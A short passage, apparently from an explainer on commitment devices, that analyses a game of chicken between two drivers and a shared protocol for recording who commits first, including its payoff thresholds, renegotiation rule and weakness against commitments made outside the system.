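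Ben could still refuse to back down, hoping Ann will lose her nerve. She should keep her commitment only if she thinks the chance that he refuses is below 2/11 (about 18%), the same threshold as for a driver deciding whether to commit blindly. The protocol makes it easier to be confident that he will yield, because both know who was first and only he can base his decision on the other's. If everyone comes to expect the second driver to yield, this becomes a convention like the traffic light.

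There is still a race at the beginning, which favors whoever has the fastest connection. But a second driver who follows the rules loses 1 instead of 10. Another rule lets the players use the delay to look for a better deal, in which the first driver agrees to withdraw if the second commits to something they both prefer, such as stopping and paying a small sum. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, there is nothing to gain from such a deal, but there would be if swerving also damaged the car.

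The main weakness is that a player can commit outside the shared system. Ann could have her real steering wheel welded in place before the system has recorded anything, or publicly instruct a reliable agent to submit a decision for her, which would make her intentions credible before the deadline. The proposed remedy is to make the system easier to use and more convincing than the alternatives, and to have its users penalize commitments made outside it. However, penalizing someone burdens whoever does it, so each user would rather leave it to the others. The system would be easiest to set up early, while none of the players knows who will be the fastest.
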